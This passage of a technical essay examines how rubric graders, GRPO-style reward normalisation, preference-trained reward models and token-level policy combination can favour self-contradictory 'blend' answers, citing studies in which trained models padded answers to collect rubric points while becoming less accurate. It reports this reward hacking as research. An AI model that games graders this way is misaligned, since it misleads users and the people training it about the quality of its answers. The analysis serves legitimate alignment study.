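If developers applied this rule to each answer, A and D would each score 0.2, and B would win whenever b was above 0.2. Siddique and colleagues apply it to averages, where the coin flip scores 0.5, so B again wins only if b is above 0.5. They note that a randomised policy can be fairer than any fixed one.

Randomising has its own problems. The 2014 survey gives clinical treatment as a case where flipping a coin may be inappropriate. On the Moon question, a coin flip would give half of all users a false answer.

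Developers can also avoid settling on one compromise by training a set of policies. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robots in *LEMUR*, weighting the rewards differently for each policy so that each person could choose the one that suited them. They still used weighted sums, so in the Moon example such a set would contain no blending policy if b were 0.3, but it could contain one if b were 0.7.

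### How a contradictory answer collects points

The value of b depends on the grader. When no program can check an answer, developers often have an AI judge grade it against a rubric, a checklist of criteria. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the usual reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Suppose the accuracy rubric gives 0.7 for stating that Apollo 11 landed and 0.3 for not denying it. The agreement rubric gives 0.7 for stating that no crewed landing took place in 1969 and 0.3 for not affirming one. A then scores (1, 0), D scores (0, 1) and B scores (0.7, 0.7). Here b is the share of points each rubric gives for including the desired statement.

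That share is high in some real rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check whether the answer's claims are true, or that something is absent, had 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. These figures make a b above 0.5 fairly plausible for a rubric that isn't designed to catch contradictions, but they aren't estimates of b, because the criteria include disclaimers and formatting and the rubrics don't pair opposite answers.

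Mistakes by the judge can raise b further. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge used in training gave credit and three stronger models all disagreed. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted one as enough. "Affirms the landing and does not deny it" has this form, so B might pass it. A grader that looked only at the opening "Yes" would also give B full marks for accuracy.

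In the same study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on such rewards for medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge. With the weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers had become longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones.

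*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar decline to the way developers add up the criteria. Under a weighted sum, a model can miss the most important criterion and make up the points with easier ones. The researchers showed this by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

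The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with several versions of the reward. Coverage is the score on the kind of detailed rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
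| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, judged as a whole | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, the proposed method | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The model trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline. Changing how the criteria were combined helped more, but no version trained by reinforcement learning gave answers as appropriate as the original model's.

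ProRubric rewrites the checklist as a few groups of criteria. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria and doesn't trigger a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care. Mahmoud and colleagues blame rubrics that leave out important failures. For blends, both the way points are combined and the missing criteria probably matter. Adding up the points gives B credit for each half, but combining the criteria differently can't penalise a contradiction that the judge never considers.

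Grouping could make blends more likely if the criteria in a group conflict. Suppose a group requires the answer to affirm the landing and to state the user's view as fact. A and D would fail, and only B would pass. This applies the smaller-reward rule to each answer. A failure clause for self-contradiction would bring B's score back to zero. The experiment didn't include conflicting criteria of this kind.

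Removing criteria at random wouldn't reliably help either. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the method behind *Rubric Dropout*, which leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. If every criterion rewards the presence of a statement, an answer that contains all the statements will pass any subset of the criteria.

In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) trained a model to write reviews of scientific papers. The reward added up scores for several aspects of each review, including both praise and criticism, plus a measure of how much the review's wording overlapped with the paper's. The grader assessed these aspects one sentence at a time, so the reward had no term for whether two sentences fitted together. With equal weights, the trained model scored higher than human reviewers and the other AI systems on both praise (0.466) and criticism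 (0.273). The study didn't count contradictions, and the reviews may have been coherent, since a reviewer can praise a paper's question and criticise its methods.

The medical experiments have the same gap. They show that models will add material to satisfy additive graders and that this material can make answers worse, but not how often it contradicts the rest of the answer.

A grader can instead judge the whole answer at once. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, an AI judge is given the full response and a human-checked reference answer. It marks the response correct or incorrect, and is instructed to reject false additional claims and contradictions. If the judge applied this rule reliably, B would get zero for accuracy however good its first half was. The method needs a trusted reference answer, which many open-ended questions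 don't have.

### What happens when developers normalise the rewards

Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each gets a score. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

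With two rewards, the usual approach is to add them before this step. A's (1, 0) and D's (0, 1) then both become 1, so training treats them the same. If a group contains only A and D, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't train the model toward either one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this loss of information is more general. Suppose two answers are scored on two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the answers' totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, even though the second answer satisfies both rewards. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts.

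For the Moon question, consider a group with one A, one D and one B. The advantages at equal weights, before GDPO's final rescaling, are:

| Method | b | A | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (add, then normalise) | 0.7 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| GRPO (add, then normalise) | 0.51 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| GDPO (normalise, then add) | 0.7 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.52 |
| GDPO (normalise, then add) | 0.51 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

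GRPO reinforces a blend that is barely ahead as strongly as one that is far ahead, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. GDPO keeps the size of the lead, so it reinforces a blend that is barely ahead only weakly. But B still comes first under both methods, and A and D still tie.

The tie persists in larger groups. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers whose rewards are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), equivalent to two As and a D. They write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, which is true of each reward separately. But when the rewards are weighted equally, the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel when added, so GDPO doesn't settle a direct conflict between the rewards.

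Normalising each reward separately can even make the blend win when the plain sum would have favoured A. Suppose the agreement reward runs only from 0 to 0.1, so that A scores (1, 0), D scores (0, 0.1) and B scores (0.7, 0.07). The plain totals are 1, 0.1 and 0.77, so A wins. GDPO puts both rewards on the same scale, which brings back the advantages in the third row of the table and makes B the winner. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, gives the usual reason for normalising separately, which is that the reward that varies most can otherwise dominate the sum. Such dominance is a problem when developers want both rewards to count, but in this example it would prevent the blend.

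In practice, GDPO outperformed GRPO on compatible or mildly competing goals. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also preserve the size of B's lead, but it reduced correct formatting to 0%.

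Another experiment rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens. Both methods quickly learned to write short responses, and accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A short correct solution can satisfy both goals, so these results don't show what would happen if no coherent answer could.

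The same kind of condition would put accuracy first on the Moon question. If an answer received the agreement reward only when its accuracy score was 1, B would score 0.7 for accuracy and 0 for agreement. Its total at equal weights would be 0.35, below A's 0.5. If the required accuracy score were 0.7 or lower, B would keep both rewards and still score higher than A.

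## Reward models learned from people who disagree

Developers often fit a single reward model to the choices of many raters instead of adding two separate rewards. Any conflict is then among the raters, and it is common. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual agreement between raters at about 65%, when random choices would agree half the time. Raters sometimes disagree sharply. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset in which several people rated each answer from 0 to 4, and 24% of the answers received both low and high ratings for correctness.

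### What the reward model learns

For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss over all comparisons.

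The reward model gets no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule, which is the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to another randomly chosen answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that training can change one answer's score without affecting the others.

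Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and suppose that every rival z is equally likely. The slope of the average loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to

average over z of [ σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) ]

At the best fit the slope is zero, so

Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

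The model therefore predicts each answer's average win rate correctly, even if it gets individual comparisons wrong. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward. (Strictly, z must include y itself, counted as a tie, but this doesn't change the order.)

### When the middle answer wins

Suppose 100 raters rank the three Moon answers as follows (the numbers are invented):

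- 55 rank them A, B, D.
- 25 rank them D, B, A.
- 20 rank them B, D, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to D | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 75% | **0.60** |
| D | 45% | 25% | – | 0.35 |

The fitted model gives B the highest reward, although 55% of the raters prefer A to both B and D. Minimising the loss puts B's reward 0.14 points above A's, and A's 0.55 points above D's. The model therefore predicts that 53% of raters prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

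Reinforcement learning can magnify this small lead. With the earlier reference policy (A at 50%, D at 45% and B at 5%), the ideal trained model would give B 28% of the time with β at 0.1 and 61% of the time with β at 0.05.

B wins because of the 20 raters who like it best. B would score exactly 0.5 if there were only two camps of any size, one ranking the answers A, B, D and the other D, B, A. The larger camp's favourite would score more, so a split between two camps is not enough to make the middle answer win.

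Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, and cite the classic criticism that this gives bland answers an advantage. A reply such as "The 1969 Moon landing remains a widely discussed event" could do well under the rule because few raters would put it last. B is less obviously acceptable, since each camp believes part of it is false.

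### Whether raters notice the contradiction

If every rater notices that B contradicts itself and ranks it last, B's Borda score is 0, while A's is 0.775 and D's is 0.725. If only a share q of each group does so, B's score falls to 0.60 × (1 − q) and A's rises to 0.55 + 0.225q, so A overtakes B once about 6% of raters notice the contradiction.

A more popular blend could keep its lead despite more objections. If 40 raters rank the answers A, B, D, another 40 rank them D, B, A, and 20 put B first and split evenly between A and D for second, B starts with a Borda score of 0.60, and A and D start with 0.45 each. B then keeps its lead until about 17% of raters notice the contradiction. The Borda theorem therefore explains bland answers directly, but contradictory ones only if most raters miss the contradiction or don't mind it.

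Some evidence suggests that many people do one or the other. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people factual questions along with replies from a fictitious AI system. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one reply, the system said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

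| Explanation of a wrong answer | Participants who agreed with the answer | Rating of the justification (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 83.3% | 5.59 |
| Self-contradictory | 69.7% | 5.13 |

The contradictions reduced agreement by about 14 percentage points. Very roughly, if 14% of raters put B last, it would lose in the first Moon example and narrowly win in the second. But the contradictions barely affected the ratings. Wrong answers with neither an explanation nor sources got only 2.81 for justification, so a self-contradictory explanation still seemed much better than none. The evidence is limited because only three replies contained contradictions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign which ones did. Two of the three contradictions were also harder to spot than the one in B, because readers had to compare figures.

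Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers whether answers contradicted themselves. For answers in the models' ordinary style, the crowdworkers marked contradictions in 0.2% and the researchers in 1.7%. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, so the 1.7% probably represents a single answer. In three of the other styles, the crowdworkers marked more contradictions than the researchers did.

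In a more informative result, crowdworkers were more likely to say that an answer contradicted itself when the researchers paired it with a prompt it wasn't written for. Whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the prompt, so these judgements partly reflect a general impression of quality. Crowdworkers could therefore overlook contradictions in a compromise answer that reads fluently.

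Raters may also stop reading before they reach the contradiction. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers so that raters had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Raters often decided before finishing, and they skipped more words near the ends of answers. B is short enough to read in full, but raters could miss the contradiction in a long answer that affirms something in its first paragraph and denies it in its last. Mouse-tracking slows people down, though, so normal reading may differ.

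Raters don't always penalise the problems they notice, either. In one example from the same study, a rater lingered on the claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and then chose the reply that contained it.

These studies suggest that raters may tolerate contradictions, but they don't show how raters would rank a blended answer against two coherent ones, which is what a Borda score measures.

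### What the reward model makes of the ratings

Even if raters always rank B last, the reward model might not learn to do so. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so it can't set each score independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, the best-fitting model can score one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

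An invented example shows how this could affect blends. Suppose the score depends on only two features, one for affirming the landing and one for denying it. A has the first, D has the second, B has both, and an evasive answer has neither. If raters compare only A, D and the evasive answer, and always rank the evasive answer last, both features get positive weights. B then gets the highest score, even though nobody has rated it.

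Adding B to the comparisons only partly fixes this. Suppose every rater ranks A and D above the evasive answer, and the evasive answer above B. No pair of weights can reproduce that order. The best fit ranks B last but the evasive answer first, even though no rater ranked it first.

Actual reward models use many more features, some of which may well track coherence. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested reward models on reasoning problems and concluded that their scores depend more on a solution's internal coherence than on whether it addresses the question. If this also holds for factual answers, reward models may score B lower than the raters' choices alone would suggest, though a coherent denial of the landing could still score well.

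### Majority votes and near-duplicates

Many developers collect several judgements of each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on these labels replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many other answers they beat in a majority vote. In the first Moon example, A beats both B and D, B beats only D, and D beats neither, so A wins.

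Majority labels don't always prevent blends. In the example with groups of 40, 40 and 20, B beats each rival by 60 to 40 and wins under both rules. A majority vote can also hide objections. If a quarter of the raters in the first example noticed the contradiction and ranked B last, B would still beat D by 56 to 44, and the label would show only that B won.

Another weakness of the Borda rule is that its result depends on which rival answers the developers include, even when the raters' opinions stay the same. Language models often write the same answer in several slightly different ways. In the first example, suppose the developers add three rewordings of A and raters find all four versions equally good. Each version of A now scores 0.52 and B scores 0.51, so A wins. If the developers add three rewordings of D instead, B scores 0.69 and A stays at 0.55.

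Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, so that a cluster of near-duplicates counts roughly as one answer. It needs a measure of how similar answers are, which could be a problem for blends. B is A plus a short clause, so a measure based on wording might treat it as a near-duplicate of A. The correction also assumes that raters' preferences change gradually as answers change, but a few words can turn a true answer into a contradiction.

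### Reward models that show disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. The reward model gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted preference is

P(raters prefer A to D) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_D) / √(s_A² + s_D²) )

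where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. A wide curve indicates that the text alone doesn't determine how raters will judge the answer. A second version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction each rater had followed. In the bell-curve version, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained only on the helpfulness choices, 77% when they trained only on the harmlessness choices, and 53% when they trained on both, so the method detected that some information was missing.

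They then ranked replies by their near-worst score (the 1st percentile) instead of their average. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply on 25% of them. The second version of their method did so on 32% with average scores, but on only 13% with near-worst scores. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

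This kind of caution could make blends more likely, because it penalises any answer that divides people, including a true one. In the first Moon example, if each answer gets 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third, and a tenth of the raters notice the contradiction, A averages 1.15 points and B 1.08. But A's scores vary more, because most raters give it either 2 or 0, while most give B 1. Wang, He and colleagues use a cautious ranking that subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from the average. This gives A 0.76 and B 0.87, which puts B, the blend, back in front.

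Later work mostly tries to describe the disagreement more accurately. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models predict similar rewards whether raters agree or split, while distributional models can identify the divisive answers. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) similarly trains AI judges to predict the full spread of human judgements.

The diffusion reward model developed by Wang, He and colleagues can represent two opposed groups of raters, which a bell curve can't do because it has only one peak. The model starts from random noise, refines it step by step into a possible score, and repeats this 32 times to build a distribution. Its scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that raters had given both low and high marks for helpfulness, but also for 38% of the answers on which raters nearly agreed, so separate clusters are only weak evidence of a real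 split. In their main tests, the researchers averaged the scores into a single number, which hides the disagreement.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes this objection more generally, arguing that methods that account for diverse preferences can still lose that diversity if they end by selecting one target. Pitis and colleagues argue that developers should make the hidden context explicit and then ask which answer is better in that context. They built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under some other context. On the Moon question, "according to NASA" and "according to this article" would call for different answers, and neither would need to be a blend. Specifying the context wouldn't help with raters who understand the question the same way but disagree about what happened in 1969.

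Ordinary comparison data may not show developers which kind of disagreement their raters have. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines when such data can separate lasting differences between raters from judgements that a forced choice conceals, such as "neither". Raters will split about evenly between A and D if they are all indifferent, but also if two equal camps strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, but two can under fairly mild conditions.

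## How an answer changes sides while it is generated

Rewards and ratings usually apply to complete answers, but a language model writes its answer one token at a time. It can't delete what it has already written, so if it then switches sides, it must either contradict its opening or retract it. Two coherent policies may also start an answer the same way and continue it differently.

In the Moon example, a full stop after "20 July 1969" gives A, and a comma followed by "though" gives B. Take policy 1 (which mostly affirms the landing) and policy 2 (which mostly denies it) from the earlier product example:

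| Policy | Opens with "Yes" | Then stops after the date (A) | Then adds the denial (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 99.9% | 95.1% | 4.9% |
| Policy 2 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 98.0% |

Policy 2 rarely opens with "Yes", but when it does, it nearly always goes on to deny the landing.

Suppose a developer runs both models side by side and averages their next-token probabilities, with equal weights at every step. The combined system opens with "Yes" 52% of the time and then adds the denial 51% of the time, so 27% of its answers are blends. If the developer instead picked one model at random to write each whole answer, only 4.9% of answers would be blends. The rates differ because, with the random choice, about 95% of answers that open with "Yes" come from policy 1, whereas fixed weights still give policy 2 half the weight after "Yes", an opening it rarely uses.

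Fine-tuning on whole answers avoids this problem in principle, because the model learns which endings go with which openings, as it did in the "Alice and Bob" experiment.

### Combining policies word by word

Developers who combine trained models during text generation often want to sample from the product of the models' probabilities for whole answers. Doing this exactly requires summing the probabilities of every possible continuation at each step, which takes far too long. Developers usually multiply the models' next-token probabilities instead, and rescale the results to add up to 1 before choosing each token. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) use a two-word example in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* to show why this gives a different result.

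Two policies have equal weights. Both choose the first word "0" with probability 3/8 and "1" with probability 5/8. After "0", both give two possible second words a 50% chance each. After "1", each policy gives a 90% chance to a different second word.

The policies agree about the first word, so combining them word by word leaves its probabilities at 3/8 and 5/8. The whole-answer product also depends on how much probability is left after multiplying the continuations:

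- After "0": √(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1
- After "1": √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6

Multiplying by the first-word probabilities gives 3/8 × 1 = 3/8 and 5/8 × 0.6 = 3/8. These are equal, so the exact target gives each opening a probability of 1/2, while word-by-word combination gives 5/8 to the opening that leads to disagreement.

In general, if h is the text so far and v is a possible next token, the whole-answer product chooses v with probability

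p(v | h) ∝ π₁(v | h)^w · π₂(v | h)^(1−w) · F(v)

where F(v) is the continuation mass, the 1 or 0.6 in the example. Word-by-word combination leaves out F(v).

Nothing in this example is contradictory. It shows only that the word-by-word method too often chooses openings after which the policies disagree. In the Moon example, though, the disagreement comes after "Yes", and one of the two endings is the blend:

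| Equal combination of policies 1 and 2 | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of whole answers | 47.6% | 4.9% | 47.6% |
| Mixture, word by word | 25.5% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Product of whole answers | 27.9% | 44.3% | 27.9% |
| Product, word by word | 33.9% | 53.9% | 12.1% |

Multiplying word by word raises B from 44% to 54%. It also raises A, because A has the same opening. If the blend opened with "No", D would gain instead of A.

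This error affects systems that combine several models during generation. A single model trained on the sum of two rewards doesn't necessarily make it, because training scores complete answers and can adjust the first word to allow for what follows.

### Why the error grows, and what it costs to correct

Before rescaling, the multiplied next-token probabilities sum to 1 if the policies agree and less than 1 if they disagree. The product of these sums over a whole answer is ρ. Kurennoy and colleagues show that the word-by-word method overproduces each answer in proportion to 1/ρ. In the two-word example, ρ is 1 after "0" and 0.6 after "1".

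These factors multiply, so if an answer contains ten such choices in a row and takes the disputed opening every time, its ρ is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The method overproduces this answer by a factor of about 165 relative to one that never takes the disputed opening. Length increases the error only when it adds points of disagreement, since words on which the policies agree leave ρ unchanged.

The correction they analyse uses Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to compute directly. The system writes several complete answers word by word and records ρ for each. It starts with the first answer and compares it with the next. If the new answer has an equal or higher ρ, the system switches to it. Otherwise it switches with a probability equal to the new answer's ρ divided by the current answer's ρ. It repeats this for every remaining candidate and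 returns the answer it holds at the end.

In the two-word example, one comparison lowers the share of the disputed opening from 5/8 to 17/32, most of the way to 1/2. In the Moon example, one comparison lowers B's share from 54% to about 50%, and further comparisons bring it towards 44%. B's share can't fall below 44% because the correction restores the whole-answer product, in which B is already the most common answer. A and B have the same ρ, so the method can't favour the coherent answer over the blend. It only shifts probability from answers that open with "Yes" to ones that open with "No".

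Every policy has to process every token of every candidate. In a small timing test, generating three candidates at once increased the average waiting time by 16–20% while roughly tripling the amount of text generated. Long answers are a bigger problem, because the method can't return an answer it never generated, and the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of disagreements. The formula implies that, for 1,000 independent copies of the two-word example, about 10¹⁴ candidates would still leave a total variation distance of around 0.5 from the target, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap.

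The correction can still help with ordinary tasks. Kurennoy and colleagues combined two versions of Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small model from Google, one trained to solve mathematics problems accurately and the other to be brief. With three candidates, the correction raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points and shortened answers by 11 to 26 tokens. When they combined versions trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, the correction with 17 candidates made replies score slightly higher on harmlessness and slightly lower on helpfulness. The researchers didn't count contradictions in either test.

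### Single tokens that change the outcome

Changing one token can also change the answer a single model gives. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", points where resampling the next token leads to very different outcomes. They found many, including punctuation marks. The choice between a full stop and a comma after "1969" would be such a fork.

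In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) went back to each position in a written answer, had the model finish the text many times from there, and recorded how often it reached each final answer. With a few samples per position, these frequencies jumped at almost every token. With hundreds, most of the jumps disappeared, and the frequencies stayed flat or drifted slowly, apart from sharp changes at a few positions. Some of these changes happened after a single token.

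This suggests that answers change sides mostly at a few points, and that most wording has little effect on the outcome. But the experiments used multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, and recorded only the final choice. The final choice doesn't show whether a fork came before the model had asserted anything, when either branch can produce a coherent answer, or after a statement like "Yes, Apollo 11 landed", when the answer can end up mixing both sides.

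### An answer that changes language

A change of side is easy to see when the conflicting instructions call for different languages. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on pairs of instructions that could not both be followed. In one test, the system prompt (the developer's instructions) required a reply entirely in English, and the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan entirely in French.

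Zeng's discussion describes a reply that starts with a long French passage and drifts into English, but the reply printed in the paper's table is entirely in French. It apologises for being unable to write a post only in French and offers one in English. In the table, the model switches to English only after Zeng changed its internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The changed model opened with almost the same French apology, then wrote an English article called "A Journey to Japan".

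With the two instructions reversed, the unmodified model did switch languages. It wrote in English that it could "only respond in French", then wrote the blog post in French. The English statement is false because it is not in French, so the reply is close to a blend. The reply also breaks both instructions, since each allowed only one language. After the intervention, the model wrote a similar English sentence and offered to write a French post but did not write it.

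The intervention was a form of steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to shift its behaviour. Zeng wanted the model to obey the system prompt more often, and derived the numbers by comparing conflicts between the system and the user with conflicts in which one instruction had majority support. Steering instead seemed to strengthen some instructions regardless of who had given them. In another test, the system prompt required at least ten uses of the word "like" and the user asked for fewer than two. Strong steering produced 20 uses. With the roles reversed, it produced 339, mostly in repetitive nonsense. These are individual examples, and adding random numbers sometimes changed the replies too, so they are weak evidence about how to prevent a switch.

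Models also switch languages without conflicting instructions. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points where Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, might switch to an unwanted language. A token in the wrong language had the highest probability 57% of the time, so always choosing the most likely token wouldn't prevent the switch. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) traced such switches to particular neurons in the late layers, and made the switches less frequent by editing those neurons. A change from affirming to denying may not work the same way, but the results show that a model can switch even when a suitable token is still among its most likely choices.

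### Is the type of answer fixed before the first word?

Researchers often study this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the model's behaviour from its activations. If a probe predicts accurately from activations at the last token of the prompt, some information about the answer is present before the model starts writing it.

Such probes work very well for refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) tested seven open models, using the answer each gives when it always takes the most likely token. Given a prompt that the model refused and one that it didn't, the probe scored the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the seven, "sorry" became the most likely first word only in the late layers, so the signal doesn't depend on the wording already being settled.

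The internal state before the first word can strongly favour one type of answer while leaving others possible. When Howard and colleagues made sampling much more random, the models still refused about 92% of the prompts they had refused before. But between 15% and 38% of those prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal in ten attempts.

Zeng also trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether a reply would follow the first instruction, the second, or neither. The probes scored above 0.89 on a similar measure, where 0.5 is chance. "Neither" included replies in a mixture of languages, so a mixed answer might be partly predictable before generation starts. But the score combined all three outcomes, so it doesn't show how well the probes predicted mixed replies.

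Other work looks at how much of an answer a model has planned. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) tests whether activations from the prompt predict overall features of the coming answer, such as its length. *LARFT* (2026) runs a similar test at the first generated token and treats a correlation with the final length as a sign of planning. But a model could plan the rough length of an answer without planning what its last clause will assert. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations during reasoning generally give limited information about later steps. Predictions became less accurate over the next eight tokens, especially for tasks that depend on factual knowledge. Longer-range planning appeared only in tasks with a regular structure. If this also holds for ordinary answers, a model could give "Yes" a high probability as the opening word without having planned how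 the sentence will end.

### Answering while objecting

A model can also combine two responses deliberately, for example by following an instruction and criticising it. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, measured this in six models. Each of the 300 main test items had two versions, an ordinary prompt and the same prompt with added pressure. One prompt asked for words of comfort for a friend whose father had died, and the version with pressure added that the tone should be excessively cheerful. The models also judged the replies without knowing which model had written them, and their judgements of their own replies didn't count.

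Two of the judges' categories cover replies in which the model complies but also objects. In one set of 100 items, the added pressure was an instruction to leave ethical considerations out of the answer, and the model sometimes gave the requested advice but openly challenged that instruction. In another set, the model had to write something with an inappropriate tone or an unkind premise, and it sometimes did so but disowned the result.

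| Model | Gave the advice but challenged the instruction (of 100) | Wrote the content but disowned it (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 17 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 30 |

The two columns rank the models very differently, so a model that rarely objects in one setting may often object in another. On a third set of 100 items, GPT-5 was the only model to compromise by declining a request to show its reasoning but still answering the question, which it did on 99 items.

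These figures don't measure how often models blend conflicting objectives incoherently, because some grading schemes put coherent and incoherent mixtures in one category. A reply that says "I think this is the wrong tone, but here is the message you asked for" is coherent, while one that says "I won't write this message" and then writes it is not. The grading prompt in *ALTSTEER* (2026) defines partial refusal as any combination of refusing and complying, including replies that contradict themselves by refusing and then answering. Its example is a reply that calls killing time at an airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it.

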